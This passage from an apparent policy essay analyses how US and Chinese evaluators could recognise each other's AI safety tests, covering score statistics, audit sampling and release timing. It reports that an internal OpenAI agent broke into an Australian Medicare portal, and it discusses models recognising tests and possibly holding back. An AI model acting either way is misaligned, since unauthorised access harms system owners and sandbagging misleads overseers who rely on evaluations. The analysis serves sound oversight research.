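The exchange would be uneven, since CAISI could rerun most of the Chinese tests after Heron's release, while the Chinese evaluator could rerun almost none of the American ones. A Chinese refusal would also have little commercial effect if Juniper were not sold in China. Beijing would therefore have reason to ask for something in return, such as supervised sessions with closed American models, equal in number to those CAISI held with Chinese ones.

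### Whether 60% and 66% are different results

The Chinese evaluator reports that Heron scored 60% on the 200 questions, below the limit of 65%. CAISI tests Heron on another 200 questions from the same pool, and it scores 66%. Some officials in Washington conclude that the Chinese evaluator cheated.

Chance could easily explain the gap. A model's score on 200 questions is an estimate of how it would do on the whole pool, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of questions. For the Chinese result, this is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 0.035. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 7 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is about 53% to 67%.

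CAISI's score also has a margin, so the margin on the difference between the two scores is larger than either score's own. It is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200 + 0.66 × 0.34 / 200), or about 9 points, which is more than the 6-point gap. With scores like these, each evaluator would need roughly 500 questions for a 6-point gap to exceed the margin.

CAISI could learn more from the same number of questions by using the Chinese evaluator's questions, because the two could then compare Heron's answers question by question. Scores of 60% and 66% mean 120 and 132 correct answers. Suppose Heron got 14 questions right only in the American test and 2 right only in the Chinese one. If the two tests were equivalent, a split at least that uneven would happen about once in 240 times, so the evaluators almost certainly did something differently. A split of 40 to 28 would be much weaker evidence of a difference,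 since chance alone would produce one at least that uneven nearly one time in five. Both splits give the same total scores, which is a good reason to exchange individual answers as well as scores.

The agreement could also avoid some arguments by saying how to treat results near the limit. For example, CAISI might require the top of the 95% range to fall below 65%. Heron's score of 60% would fail because its range reaches 67%. The model would need a score of about 58% or lower to pass. The company could instead ask for a longer test, which would narrow the range.

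A result of zero needs the same care. If Heron gave no dangerous answers in 100 attempts, its true rate could still be as high as 3%, because a model with that rate would give none in 100 attempts about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Even at that rate, an attacker who kept asking would probably get a dangerous answer eventually.

### How many findings to check

CAISI could not rerun everything, and recognition is meant to spare it from having to. Suppose the Chinese evaluator sends it several hundred findings on various models over a year, one in ten is wrong, and CAISI reruns 20 at random. The chance that all 20 are correct is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so CAISI has about an 88% chance of catching at least one wrong finding.

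| Share of findings that are wrong | Chance of catching one with 20 reruns | With 50 | With 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 99% | Over 99% |
| 5% | 64% | 92% | 99% |
| 1% | 18% | 39% | 63% |

A modest audit therefore usually exposes a careless evaluator but often misses the rare errors of one that is nearly always right. That is tolerable for an aircraft reading light, but less so for an evaluation of biological weapons risk, where a single wrong finding could matter more than all the others combined.

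These figures hold only if a rerun always exposes a wrong finding. If it exposes one only half the time, an error rate of 10% is as hard to detect as 5% would otherwise be, and CAISI's chance of detecting it falls from 88% to 64%. Even if CAISI reran 20 findings and found nothing wrong, the true share of wrong findings could be as high as 14%, since that rate would produce a clean audit about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰).

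Random selection guards well against carelessness but poorly against selective cheating. An evaluator protecting one national champion might report honestly on every other company, and 20 random reruns might miss the champion's model. CAISI could also rerun the tests behind every finding close to a limit and every finding on the most capable models. The random reruns would still be worth keeping, because the Chinese evaluator could not predict them.

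### Why a repeat test may still mislead

These calculations account only for random error. If both evaluators make the same mistake, a repeat test will reproduce it, and their agreement will make the wrong answer look more reliable.

Weak elicitation is probably the most common shared mistake. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities is only a claim about one test configuration unless it explains how the tester elicited them. It cites work by METR, a private evaluator, in which better elicitation changed the results on certain tasks much more than switching to a different version of the model did. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave models larger budgets of text to work with and let them submit answers repeatedly. It treats even those results as a conservative lower bound because it did not try more elaborate methods.

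A real biological evaluation shows how this could affect Heron. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Beam's developer compared the model with 12 open models, including Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3, and judged that Beam would have only a limited effect on the risk of biological weapons. Each model answered the knowledge questions in a single turn, without tools or worked examples. This is a fair way to compare models, but it is weaker evidence about what a person could do by working with one for weeks. Some models copied a dollar sign literally into otherwise clear answers, and the scoring treated those answers as missing. A foreign evaluator that followed the same protocol exactly would treat them as missing too and get the same scores.

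The form of the questions can mislead too. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) studied how measured safety changes with the test format and with the scaffold, the software around the model that divides up its work. From results on less dangerous subjects, it predicts that multiple-choice tests would misjudge the real chemical and biological risks. That prediction is not yet a finding, but it is a reason to doubt CAISI's hypothetical 200-question test and to give more weight to the trial with graduates.

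Heron might also recognise that it was being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models to tell test prompts from ordinary ones. Given one prompt of each kind, the classifier at its best could pick out the test prompt more than 70% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that a similar signal grew with model size across 15 open models.

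These two studies show that models carry information about whether they face a test, but not that they act on it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which ran eight experiments across 37 open models, treats recognition and changed behaviour as separate questions. It argues that safety claims based on standard tests can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness they measure. If Heron held back during tests, it would probably do so in both Washington and Beijing, and CAISI's rerun would confirm a false result.

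Contamination, where a model has seen the test questions during training, can make the model look more or less dangerous than it is. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that contamination can inflate a model's apparent capability. On Heron's virology test, this would be a fairly safe error because the model would look more dangerous than it was. On a test of refusals, contamination could hide a danger, because a company could train Heron to refuse the exact requests in a public test and the model might still answer the same requests in different words. Keeping the questions secret avoids this but makes the findings harder for anyone else to check.

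Finally, the safeguards may change between the two tests. If the Chinese evaluator tested Heron's online service in March and CAISI tested it in April, a different result might mean only that the company had adjusted a filter. Matching results wouldn't establish much about the service's safeguards in May. CAISI can rule out some of these explanations by using its own elicitation and questions on the few tests that matter most, but it has no equally good remedy for a model that behaves differently when it is being tested.

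### Seven weeks for an approval

Streamlined validation, the quickest aviation route to a new approval, can take 35 working days, or seven weeks, which could be too slow to keep up with AI releases. Google DeepMind released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), so approval of the first could have arrived as the company was releasing the fourth.

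The real wait would be longer than seven weeks, because the home evaluation also takes time, and early AI models would need a full review, which has no time limit.

Most of this delay comes from aviation's administrative habits rather than from testing. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra in only 18 days. CAISI could work alongside the Chinese evaluator from the start, as aviation authorities may do in a technical validation, and give its answer within days of the Chinese evaluator's.

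It could also approve a family of models within stated limits, so that a new version would need only a quick repeat of the 200 questions. Many releases are small improvements. Neon, for instance, scored one point higher than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis' general index, although a general index is a poor measure of ability in biology.

By approving families, however, CAISI could miss a large change that happens in small steps. Two tests of 200 questions can't reliably detect a rise of 5 points. If Heron's score rose by 5 points with each of four updates, no single rise would look significant, yet the score would have gone from 60% to 80%. CAISI would have to compare each version with the one it originally approved rather than the previous one.

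### What late notice cost Australia

An approval also needs arrangements for what happens when something goes wrong, and an incident in Australia in 2026 showed how poor the present ones are. Someone at OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. Then, in the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a different government portal, which holds statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme.

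Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and texts that a minister released to parliament.

| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 83 |
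| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a security flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has heard by about this date | 92 |

For 83 days, the agency did not know about a flaw that at least one AI agent had already found and used. Anyone else who found it could have used it too. OpenAI told the agency that its review had found no evidence that the AI agent reached patients' records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor. But Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that he also called the incident "completely unacceptable".

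OpenAI's reputation in Australia also suffered. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for the unauthorised access and admits that it should have handled its response better. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* that the company also set up a local taskforce on AI cyber risk.

In November the government announced an AI safety regulator, which ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) describes as a response to the incident. Companies that fail to notify the government "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents would face significant penalties. The details are still open. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the official review asked for reporting deadlines to be considered but set no rule or start date.

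A deadline would have removed only part of the delay. The longest part, up to 54 days, passed before OpenAI's staff recorded the incident, which they found by looking back through billions of test and training runs. If a rule had required notice within three days of that record, Australia would have heard in mid-August, about four weeks sooner but still eight weeks late. To give notice earlier than that, the company would have had to monitor its agents as they worked.

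OpenAI also sent its warning to an inbox for tips from the public, where nobody read it for almost 36 hours. The aviation procedures avoid this problem by listing the responsible offices and their addresses in an appendix.

The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. An agreement that covered only approved, released models would have given Australia no right to hear about it.

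### Duties after Heron's approval

The two governments could adapt aviation's rule on reporting unsafe conditions to cover AI incidents. The Chinese evaluator would tell CAISI if Heron, or an unreleased version of it, broke into an American system or gave someone real help with a weapon. The deadline might be a day if the danger continued and three days otherwise. An aviation regulator that orders a repair must also provide instructions, say whether parts are available and estimate the hours of work. The sender of an AI notice should likewise tell the recipient what to patch or block. The recipient would need to promise not to exploit the flaw, and the sender would have to decide whether to believe that promise.

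Version notices would cover retraining, new tools, weaker filters and any plan to publish a closed model's weights. They should also cover changes in who may use the model. *ABC-Bench* suggests giving some risky abilities only to certain users, so a single model name could cover one version for the public and a less restricted one for accredited biologists. Approval of the public version should not extend to the biologists' version. Publishing the weights would change the danger so much that the company should have to apply again.

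In aviation, an authority that revokes a certificate must tell the other authority immediately. The other then investigates and decides for itself, and it may keep the aircraft flying if it has enough information to take over the monitoring. CAISI would likewise make its own decision if the Chinese evaluator withdrew its finding on Heron. The company could shut down a closed model within hours, but if the weights were already published, a withdrawal would be little more than a warning that hosting companies and government offices could act on.

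Companies also lose interest in old models long before people stop using them. China does not allow a manufacturer to surrender the type certificate of a Chinese design. The FAA allows surrender, but it keeps looking after the design until it ends the certificate or issues a new one. Heron's maker might stop supporting the model after six months, while copies ran for years on other people's computers. The Chinese evaluator would have to keep collecting reports about Heron and passing them to CAISI, and it would need staff and money to do this even though the model no longer earned its maker anything.
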